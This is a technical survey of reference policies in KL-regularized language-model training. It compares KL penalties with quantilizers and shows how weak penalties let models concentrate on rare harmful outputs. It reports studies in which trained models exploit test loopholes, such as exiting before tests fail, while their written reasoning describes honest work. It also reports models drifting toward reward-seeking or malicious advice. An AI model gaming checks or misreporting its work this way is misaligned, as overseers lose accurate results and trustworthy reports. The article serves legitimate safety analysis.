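# Choosing the reference checkpoint in KL-regularized training: instruction-tuned models, moving anchors and resets

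## Reference policies, KL penalties and quantilizers

A reference policy is a saved copy of a language model, or checkpoint, that the model has to stay near during further training. Developers use one when they train a model by reinforcement learning or on human preferences. The model's score rises with the reward its responses earn and falls with its distance from the checkpoint. Developers usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same responses.

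The practical reason for the penalty is that rewards are imperfect. Training a model too hard toward one reward makes its behaviour elsewhere worse, which practitioners call over-optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists symptoms including repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in a wildly wrong answer.

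The choice of reference policy also matters for AI safety. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a decision rule called a quantilizer, which picks at random among the better actions of some trusted distribution instead of picking the best action. She proved a limit on how much more harm it can do than the trusted distribution does. Training under a KL penalty looks like a softened version of this rule, with the reference policy as the trusted distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call the two approaches "closely related". If the likeness holds, a model that stays near a harmless checkpoint should be nearly harmless itself. That inference can fail because the checkpoint does not deserve the trust, or for the purely mathematical reason that the KL divergence is too weak a limit.

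### The training pipeline and its three policies

Most language models go through four kinds of training, though laboratories reorder, merge and repeat them. In pretraining, which comes first, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues this prediction training on example responses to instructions, which produces the instruction-tuned checkpoint. In preference optimization, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. The last kind, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, bases the reward on a check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a test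 passes, without a preference model.

A language model can be seen as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A reinforcement learning run involves three policies. The learner is the policy in training. The sampling policy is the recent copy of the learner that generated the current batch of responses. The reference policy is the checkpoint from which the penalty measures divergence. According to Lambert, it is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In the simplest setup, all three start with the same weights. The learner then changes at every update, the sampling policy is updated to match it with each new batch, and the reference policy stays fixed.

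Training uses a separate sampling policy because generating text is slow. A run generates a large batch of responses and takes several update steps on it before generating again with the new weights. The old responses are useful for improving the learner only while the learner still resembles the policy that generated them. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) therefore clip the ratio between the learner's probability for a token and the sampling policy's, so that pushing the ratio past a set range does not improve the objective.

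Such a clip limits how far the learner moves per batch, but it doesn't act as an anchor because the point it measures from moves too. Suppose a rule let any response's probability grow by at most 5 percent per batch. A response that began at probability 0.0001 could exceed 0.5 after 175 batches without ever breaking the rule. Keeping each KL step small doesn't bound the total divergence either, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues prove that two policies can each be within an arbitrarily small divergence of a third while the divergence between the first two is infinite.

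Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that 2026 recipes for tool-using models are dropping the penalty toward the reference policy, and that attention has moved to drift from the sampling policy. Recipes without the penalty still regularize, but they have no term that keeps the learner near a trusted checkpoint.

### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

Fix one prompt. Write π(y) for the learner's probability of response y, π_ref(y) for the reference policy's, and r(y) for the reward. The divergence in the penalty is

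KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

where the sum runs over all responses and the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. It is the average log-ratio over the learner's own samples. To estimate it, a training program samples a response from the learner, computes the log-probability of each token under both models, subtracts, and adds up the differences.

The KL penalty is asymmetric in that it is large when the learner often produces outputs that the reference policy almost never produces, but small when the learner only stops producing some of the reference policy's outputs. A learner that drops half of the reference policy's probability mass and keeps the other half in proportion has a penalty of ln 2, about 0.7 nats, regardless of which outputs it dropped.

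Training maximizes average reward minus the weighted penalty:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The weight β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert derives it in a few lines. Divide J by −β, which turns the maximization into a minimization of

E_π[ ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

Now define Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and let π_opt be the distribution

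π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms of this definition and substituting turns the quantity to minimize into KL(π ‖ π_opt) − ln Z. Since ln Z does not depend on the learner, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, the minimum is at π = π_opt. This distribution is the exponential tilt of the reference policy, which multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and then rescales them.

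Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. At β = 0.25, the tilt changes the probabilities to about 0.21, 0.63 and 0.16. At β = 0.1, they become about 0.003, 0.16 and 0.83, so the response that the reference policy gave one time in a hundred becomes the usual one. If that response earned its reward through a flaw in the reward function, the KL penalty has done little to stop the policy from exploiting the flaw.

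A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the tilt. This gives little protection in language models, because their output layer gives every token at least a tiny probability.

The weight β also does not determine how far the learner moves from the reference policy, because the divergence at the optimum depends on the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The first work to apply RLHF to language models therefore set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β. The controller raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2 percent per step. Lambert writes that later practice went back to a small constant β or used no KL penalty.

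### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a reward model and a reinforcement learning loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) removed both by training on preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss, which is designed to reach the same optimum.

It works by reading the exponential tilt backwards. If a policy is the optimum for some reward, then that reward must be

r(y) = β · ln[ π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β · ln Z.

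So any policy, set against a reference policy, implies a reward function. A standard model of preferences holds that a judge prefers response w over response l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the next step, which is to substitute the implied reward into this model. The term in Z is the same for both responses and cancels, which is fortunate, since nobody can sum over every possible response. The loss for one pair is then

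−ln σ( β · ln[ π(w) / π_ref(w) ] − β · ln[ π(l) / π_ref(l) ] ).

The reference policy is the denominator of both ratios, so the loss depends only on how the learner's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. If the learner begins as a copy of the reference policy, both logarithms start at zero and the loss on every pair starts at ln 2. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, stresses that the reward and the reference policy are fixed in the underlying objective and only the learner varies. Training on the same preference data with a different reference policy would lead to a different optimum.

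As before, β determines how far DPO lets the learner move. If judges prefer w to l nine times in ten, a perfect fit requires the two log-ratios to differ by (ln 9)/β. This shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of 9 when β = 1, and by a factor of 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion, when β = 0.1. If every recorded judgment of a pair favors the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

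The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A learner that halves the probability of both responses gets the same loss as one that leaves both alone, and the lost probability goes to other responses, which may appear nowhere in the data. Lambert describes a common fix, which adds a term that rewards the learner for keeping the preferred response likely in absolute terms. The KL limit in DPO is a property of the exact optimum. The loss does not measure it, and away from the training pairs it holds only to the extent that the network's generalization preserves it.

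### Quantilizers and their bound

Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, γ, over actions, a utility function and a fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, suggests that γ could weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, takes them from the top until their total probability under γ reaches q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to γ. If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. With q = 1 the quantilizer samples from γ itself, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches an ordinary maximizer.

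With q = 0.1, the rule takes all of the best of the three responses above, which has probability 0.01, and a probability of 0.09 from the next best. Dividing by q gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The best response is now ten times as likely as before, which is the largest increase any choice of rewards could produce.

That ceiling is the source of the guarantee. Let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Inside the chosen slice Q(a) = γ(a)/q, at the cut it is smaller, and outside it is zero, so the density ratio Q(a)/γ(a) never exceeds 1/q. Now let c(a) be a cost that the utility function leaves out. It may take any values that are not negative, and nobody needs to know what they are. Then

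E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c].

The expected cost of the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution γ. If an action drawn from γ does serious harm with probability 0.0001, an action drawn from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so with probability at most 0.001. The probability reaches 0.001 only if every harmful action ranks in the top tenth, and it stays at 0.0001 if harm is unrelated to the ranking. The bound also covers the size of the damage. If the harm costs a million dollars, the average loss per action is $100 under γ and at most $1,000 under the quantilizer.

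No rule with a larger density ratio can guarantee as low a bound on expected cost. If a policy makes some action t times as likely as γ does, then in the worst case all of the hidden cost falls on that action, and the policy's expected cost is t times that of the base distribution. Among the rules that keep every ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer gets the highest expected utility because it puts as much probability as allowed on the best actions. MIRI's announcement also states this optimality result, but notes that it depends on the choice of γ and that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

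Best-of-N sampling, a widely used technique, has the same guarantee as a quantilizer. A program draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. The chance that a given response appears among the N draws is at most N times its probability on one draw, so the density ratio never exceeds N, whatever the reward. In this respect, best-of-10 is as safe as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

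### What a KL limit permits

A quantilizer limits the density ratio for every action. A KL limit only restrains the average of its logarithm, and an average can hide a very large value. Take an event, such as a harmful response, that has probability p under the reference policy and s under the learner. Sort all responses into two bins, harmful and other. Lumping responses together can only lower a KL divergence, so

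KL ≥ s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln[ (1 − s)/(1 − p) ].

The right-hand side equals s · ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s. That entropy is at most ln 2. Rearranged, this gives a ceiling on the event's new probability:

s ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For p = 0.0001 and a divergence of 1 nat, the ceiling is 1.69/9.21, or about 0.18. This is slightly loose, since solving the two-bin inequality exactly gives a maximum near 0.16. A learner can reach that maximum by scaling the probabilities of all harmful responses up by one factor and those of all other responses down by another. The resulting policy is also an exponential tilt, produced by a reward of 1 on harmful responses and 0 on the rest, with β at about 0.13.

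A quantilizer with the same divergence is far more constrained. Its density ratio is 1/q for nearly every action it takes, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q), and a divergence of 1 nat means q is about 0.37. Its probability of harm is then at most 0.0001/0.37, or less than 0.0003. The gap widens as the event gets rarer.

| Probability under the reference policy | Ceiling at 1 nat of KL | Exact maximum at 1 nat | Quantilizer at 1 nat |
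|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.027 |
| 0.0001 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.00027 |
| 0.000001 | 0.12 | 0.095 | 0.0000027 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 0.000000027 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the event becomes a million times rarer under the reference policy, but the highest probability a KL-limited learner can give it falls only about fivefold. This is awkward for safety arguments, which are mostly about rare and severe events. As an event becomes rarer and proportionally more harmful, the expected harm under the base distribution stays the same, and so does the quantilizer's bound, but the KL-limited learner's worst-case expected harm grows without limit.

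A KL limit of one nat is strict compared with those used in experiments. If an event has probability p under the reference policy, a learner must diverge from that policy by ln(1/p) nats to make the event certain. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the learner do every time what the reference policy does only once in 22,000 responses. With 20 nats, the figure is once in 485 million.

Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with these budgets. Their learner, built on the open-weight language model Mixtral, played a teacher talking with a student played by unmodified Mixtral. Its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a separate classifier. The researchers first tried a constant penalty. Once the learner found a strategy with high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the learner from making progress.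 So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed total divergence per conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to draw empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Once an exchange had gone silent, keeping it silent added almost no divergence, because Mixtral already assigns a high probability to continued silence. With 10 nats, the teacher used most of its budget on switching to silence and succeeded part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in about 85 percent of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in about 89 percent.

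Ten nats over a 256-token transcript is less than 0.04 nats per token, which makes the constraint look tight, so Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. The same experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim in their introduction that the KL penalty keeps bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. That claim holds only when the total divergence is small compared with ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the bad outcome under the base policy.

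The case for KL is stronger when it is compared with total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event. A total variation limit of 0.1 would let a learner give probability 0.1 to something the reference policy never does, whereas any finite KL limit keeps that probability at zero. KL is thus a stronger constraint than total variation and a weaker one than the density ratio, but it is closer to total variation than the usual safety argument would need.

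### Why the comparison with quantilizers survives

Both rules still reweight a base distribution in favour of higher utility. The quantilizer's weight is 1/q above the cut and zero below it, while the exponential tilt's weight rises smoothly with reward and is never zero. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility under a cap on every density ratio, and the exponential tilt, for some value of β, maximizes it under a cap on the KL divergence. People call KL-regularized training soft quantilization because of these similarities.

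For bounded rewards, the tilt also has a guarantee like the quantilizer's. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1, and no response can become more than exp(1/β) times likelier under the tilt than under the reference policy. Taylor's proof then still holds with exp(1/β) in place of 1/q. To match a quantilizer with q = 0.1, β has to be about 0.43. Lambert gives 0.05 as the constant in open-instruct, a public training library. With rewards between 0 and 1, that value allows a density ratio of up to 485 million, so the bound gives no protection against an event with probability 0.0001 under the reference policy. Whether KL-regularized training acts as quantilization in practice therefore depends on the size of β relative to the rewards, and the values in common use are mostly too small.

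Even a large β guarantees this bound only for the exact optimum. A real run stops after a finite number of updates, with whatever policy the network has reached by then. The logged divergence is an average over sampled responses, so a response that the learner gives once in a million samples will rarely be included in it, even if the reference policy would give that response only once in a trillion.

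How random a selection rule is matters less than the distribution it samples from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example meant to show that quantilizers beat other kinds of randomness. An agent has many actions. One leads to an honest state with reward just under 1, and the rest lead to a corrupt state that displays a reward of 1 but is really worth 0. A soft-max agent, which chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their apparent value, spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The paper's quantilizer ends up in the honest state half the time.

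But the soft-max agent is an exponential tilt of the uniform distribution over actions, while their quantilizer draws uniformly from states. A quantilizer based on the uniform distribution over actions would do no better than the soft-max agent, because almost every action in that distribution leads to the corrupt state. Taylor's bound would still hold, but it is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, which is already close to the maximum.

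## What it takes to trust a base distribution

Taylor's bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it only helps a developer who has reason to think that this cost is small. For a language model held near a reference policy, the full safety argument has four premises:

1. The reference policy's expected cost is low on the inputs that the model will meet in deployment.
2. It is low even for kinds of cost that nobody has specified.
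3. The trained model's density ratio to that same reference policy has a known and modest ceiling.
4. The resulting bound is still small when added up over every use of the model.

The inputs matter because the bound applies to each prompt separately. Suppose developers measured the reference policy on homework questions, and a customer then gives the trained model access to a payment system. The bound still holds, but it is now a multiple of a number that nobody has measured for the reference policy on payment tasks.

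Unspecified costs are the main reason to use a quantilizer. If developers can write a cost down, they can subtract it from the reward. So if they know only that the reference policy avoids the harms on their list, staying near it adds little to penalizing those harms directly.

Without a ceiling on the density ratio, a KL limit still lets the learner concentrate on the reference policy's rarest and worst outputs. The ceiling also has to apply to the distribution that developers have reason to trust. If they trust the pretrained model but penalize divergence from a later checkpoint, their bound is relative to that checkpoint instead of the pretrained model.

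Finally, rare harms add up over many responses. If the reference policy does harm once in 10,000 responses, it does so about 1,000 times in 10 million responses, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so 10,000 times. In a task with many steps, the increases in probability multiply. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.1 can make one particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep the bound useful, the agent would have to quantilize over whole plans.

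### Where trusted distributions come from

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) states the quantilizer's guarantee in terms of error. If a proxy overestimates the true value of actions by less than c on average under the trusted distribution, the average overestimate is at most c/f for a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction f. A developer can pick an acceptable risk r and set f = c/r. With c = 0.001 and r = 0.01, that gives f = 0.1. But if the true average error is 0.02, the risk can be as high as 0.2, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the calculation.

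They ask where trusted distributions come from, how anyone would estimate c, and how to choose r. They also worry that raising r seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Lowering β has the same effect in KL-regularized training. Another worry is that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

*Embedded Agency* leaves these questions open. People who trust a language model's reference policy can base that trust on where the policy came from, how it performed in tests or how coherent it is, and these grounds support quite different premises.

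Provenance means that the distribution imitates people. People going about ordinary business seldom cause disasters, including disasters nobody has thought to list, so provenance is the only one of these grounds that covers unspecified harms. Its weakness is that a pretrained model imitates everything people write, including threats, malware and bad medical advice, which don't show how careful people respond when someone asks them for help.

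Testing a checkpoint provides evidence about the actual model rather than an idealized source, but bounding the rate of rare events takes many samples. If testers see no harmful response in n independent samples, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. They need 30,000 clean samples to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, and 300 million to show that it is below one in 100 million. Testers also find only the harms they look for, on the inputs they try.

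Coherence means that the text is fluent and sensible. It is the easiest property to check, but it reveals almost nothing about how harmful the text could be. An answer that gives the maximum adult dose of paracetamol as 40 grams a day reads as well as one that gives it as 4 grams, but it could kill someone. A whole model can also be fluent and harmful, so a coherence check would not rule it out as a reference policy. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning on insecure code led models to give malicious advice and assert that humans should be enslaved.

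### Sentences and plans

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspects that the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences, where it keeps a model from producing gibberish but does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could then still write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat on the task. As of October 2026, the thread had no reply to this objection.

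The commenter is wrong about what the KL term measures, because the KL divergence over whole responses covers plans as well as wording. If the reference policy would adopt some plan only once in a thousand responses, a learner that always adopts it incurs a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The plan adds this amount only once, however long the resulting text is, while gibberish adds to the divergence at every token. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of 133 tokens that a reward model would score highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 chat, an open-weight model, so a learner that always wrote it would have a divergence of about 1,340 nats. A penalty can thus be strict enough to rule out gibberish completely and still be far too lax to rule out a bad plan, so the commenter is mostly right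 about what the KL term prevents.

An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute is consistent with this. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open-weight models on programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes, such as exiting the program before the tests could fail. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. They tried β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and every model learned to exploit the loopholes at most of these values.

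With the penalty on, the models more often described an honest attempt at the problem in their written reasoning while writing code that cheated. The penalty had apparently preserved the look of the original text better than the behaviour. The researchers saw less misalignment on unrelated tests with a penalty, though not in every case. Among the runs they single out as especially misaligned, the smallest model scored 18 percent on the Frame Colleague test both without a penalty (β = 0) and at β = 0.02.

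These penalties were weak, however. At β = 0.02, when one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the exact optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing it over the other by exp(50). The result is evidence about penalties of the size developers often use, but a very tight penalty was not tested.

### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) view the penalty more favourably in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They observe that pure reward maximization makes a language model collapse onto whatever scores highest. They then show that KL-regularized training is equivalent to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) serves as the evidence, and the exponential tilt is the posterior.

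Treating the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence separates two questions that people often confuse: whether the target distribution is good, and whether training gets close to it. It also makes β easier to interpret. At β = 1, the evidence for a response has weight exp(reward). At β = 0.05, that weight is raised to the twentieth power, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twenty times, so the prior has little influence.

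In online discussions of this view, critics objected that closeness to human text has no value in itself. They argued that a system that makes decisions should choose the best option, that randomness only interferes with this, and that developers who want varied outputs can reward variety. They considered the penalty useful because it keeps the model exploring and makes it change slowly enough for the reward model to stay accurate.

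Defenders answered that rewards for difficult tasks may never be good enough to optimize without restraint. If human text already roughly matches what people want, the prior makes up for some of what the reward misses, and the reward only has to be accurate on the kinds of text people write.

The disagreement is about how good rewards can get. Someone who expects accurate feedback on everything doesn't need a trusted base distribution, whereas quantilization assumes such feedback isn't available. But defenders of the base distribution rely on where it came from, which the Bayesian argument doesn't establish. Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior, and a prior that gives too much probability to harmful behavior can still yield a posterior that does the same, even when the update is correct.

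### An imitator is looser than the people it imitates

Cohen and colleagues argue that even if the people behind the data are trustworthy, a learner can stay close to a model of these people and still do things none of them would do.

Part of the reason is the direction of the divergence. An imitator learns to give high probability to what people did, which keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small but barely penalizes it for adding behaviour of its own. If the imitator puts 1 percent of its probability on things no person would do and otherwise matches people, the divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A learner regularized to the imitator can then do only those things while its divergence from the imitator is just ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, even though its divergence from people is infinite.

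The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows why even an ideal imitator has to leave such room. Their imitator is a Bayesian that considers every computable model of the people it watches, and each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight. For any of these models, there is a variant that behaves identically until some simple event that has never yet happened, then pursues near-maximal reward. The variant needs Δ extra bits of code to specify the event, the reward function, how much reward to aim for and a search procedure.

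Because the event has never happened, the original and the variant have made identical predictions so far, and past data cannot favour either. The imitator must therefore assign at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of its total belief to the reward-seeking variants. When the event happens, a learner can switch to reward-seeking and continue indefinitely, adding at most Δ · ln 2 nats in total to its KL divergence from the imitator. For an illustrative Δ of 20 bits, this bound is about 14 nats.

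More data helps little. It turns some unprecedented events into precedented ones, so the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

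A quantilizer built on the same imitator is also vulnerable, but much less so. In the 20-bit example, suppose the imitator turns to reward-seeking after the event with a probability of one in a million. The learner, with a KL limit of 14 nats, can then seek reward every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to trusting a KL limit around an imitator, but a milder objection to trusting the imitator itself.

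Nobody trains ideal Bayesian imitators, and the paper concedes that present systems are too weak to show the full failure. Its experiment, in which a teacher learned to send empty messages, tests only part of the argument. A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the base model produces it in one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers find it implausible that real teachers keep answering a student with nothing even that often. If they are right, which is a reasonable guess about the data, the learner was further from people than from the model of people. When the researchers lengthened the conversation under the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. They did not test whether reward-seeking strategies are simple in general, which the theorem also requires.

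Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would take a weighted average. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

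As long as the true model of the demonstrators is in the imitator's set of models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrators. A ceiling on the density ratio carries over in the same way, so a quantilizer that uses the imitator as its base would also keep its bound relative to the demonstrators. The method is intractable in its current form. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible approximation, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

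### Heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues study errors in the reward, not where the reference policy came from. They write the reward as true utility plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty makes the error harmless. This depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x, and light-tailed otherwise.

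"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any target average reward within any KL limit above zero. It does so by very occasionally producing outputs with extreme rewards. Suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t² under the reference policy, and the learner raises this to 10/t. That adds about 10 to its average reward whatever t is. The divergence is about 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. If the probability had instead been exp(−t), as in a light-tailed distribution, the same gain would have required a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of t.

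If the errors are heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, the average reward can therefore grow without limit while utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes expected utility grow without limit.

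"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieved nothing, not that it did damage. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, and harm may well be one, with most incidents trivial and a few enormous. If so, no KL limit above zero bounds the learner's expected harm, even if the reference policy's expected harm is small. A ceiling of 10 on the density ratio would still keep the learner's expected harm to at most ten times the reference policy's. Expected harm would also be hard to estimate by testing, because the average depends on a few huge incidents that a sample of ordinary ones leaves out.

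The evidence so far on whether real reward errors have heavy tails is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with one of them. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The high-scoring gibberish string from their search wasn't worth exploiting either, because using it in 1 percent of responses would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

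They still expect that future rewards could be heavy-tailed, because many real-world quantities are, and they doubt that error and utility are independent in practice. A bounded reward, such as a simple pass-or-fail check, avoids catastrophic Goodhart altogether, but it does not limit the harm that a passing response can do.

### Quantilization by accident

According to an argument from the alignment forums, developers adopted the KL penalty mostly because outputs became incoherent without it, not for safety. As a result, they were unintentionally doing something like quantilization, with the pretrained model as the trusted distribution. They could stop doing so just as unintentionally if they train a model in many stages and penalize each stage only for divergence from the previous stage's model. The model can then drift far from the pretrained one in small steps while its outputs remain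 sensible.

The argument probably overstates how much there was to lose. At the usual values of β, the penalty gave little of a quantilizer's protection even when the reference policy was the pretrained model, and a pretrained model is itself a doubtful thing to trust. The warning about stages is still sound, because it identifies the ground for trust that developers would notice losing, which is coherence. They introduced the penalty to protect coherence, and a penalty against the previous stage still does. Provenance, however, weakens with every stage, and testing applies only to the checkpoints that somebody tested.

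On-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own samples, may slow this drift even without an explicit penalty. *RL's Razor* reports that, among the many ways to solve a new task, on-policy RL favours those closest in KL to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end arbitrarily far from it. But this tendency doesn't limit how far the model can drift, and the "original model" is whichever one the run started from.

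## The instruction-tuned checkpoint as the reference

Most pipelines start reinforcement learning from the instruction-tuned checkpoint and also use it as the reference policy. The earliest work with language models used the pretrained model as the reference. Researchers at OpenAI moved the reference away from the pretrained model over three papers between 2019 and 2022. Their stated reasons were to get useful answers and accurate rewards, not to limit harm, which is what a trusted base distribution is meant to do.

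### From the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. Both tasks suit a model that only continues text. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of a post and let the model continue. The reference policy was the model that reinforcement learning started from. For summaries this was GPT-2 itself, and for the style tasks it was GPT-2 after some further training on books.

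Even this reference was not quite the pretrained distribution. To get better samples, the researchers divided the model's logits, the scores behind its token probabilities, by 0.7 or 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 squares every token's probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these become 0.69 and 0.31. A 75-token summary that uses the more likely token at every such choice becomes about 46,000 times as probable.

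They gave three purposes for the penalty. It kept the outputs varied and kept the learner in the range where the reward model was accurate. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first fine-tuned their models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. This supervised model became both the starting point and the reference policy. They kept the first two purposes, and the second helps explain why the reference moved. The supervised model had written many of the summaries that labelers compared to train the reward model, so keeping the learner close to the supervised model kept its outputs similar to the reward model's training data.

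Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. Here a pretrained model has a more basic fault, since it may continue a prompt instead of answering it. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts. That is a plausible continuation on a web page, where one writing exercise often follows another, but it is useless to the person asking. So about 40 contractors helped write example responses, and the SFT model trained on them became the reference.

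This fault can also make a pretrained model look safer than it is. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT gave actual advice, such as switching bar codes. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate a point, so the responses don't show how often either model behaves this way. But if a pretrained model seldom gives harmful answers partly because it seldom answers at all, its low measured harm on instructions is poor evidence about any model that has learned to respond.

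### InstructGPT's test of GPT-3 as the reference

A pretrained reference would not have stopped InstructGPT from answering. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 answers one question about a piece of code about half the time. With GPT-3 as the reference, a learner that always answers adds ln 2, or 0.7 nats, to the KL divergence for that choice. If GPT-3 answered only one time in a hundred, the learner would still add only 4.6 nats.

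"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested both the SFT model and GPT-3 as the reference. Reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on reading-comprehension benchmarks, and the experiment was meant to show whether a stronger KL penalty would restore them. Raising β as far as 2.0, 100 times the default, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model never fully restored the scores, and the reward fell significantly at the highest values. Using GPT-3 as the reference instead of the SFT model gave "similar results". The main text and the appendix disagree about which reference was used for the published curves, but the stated conclusion covers both.

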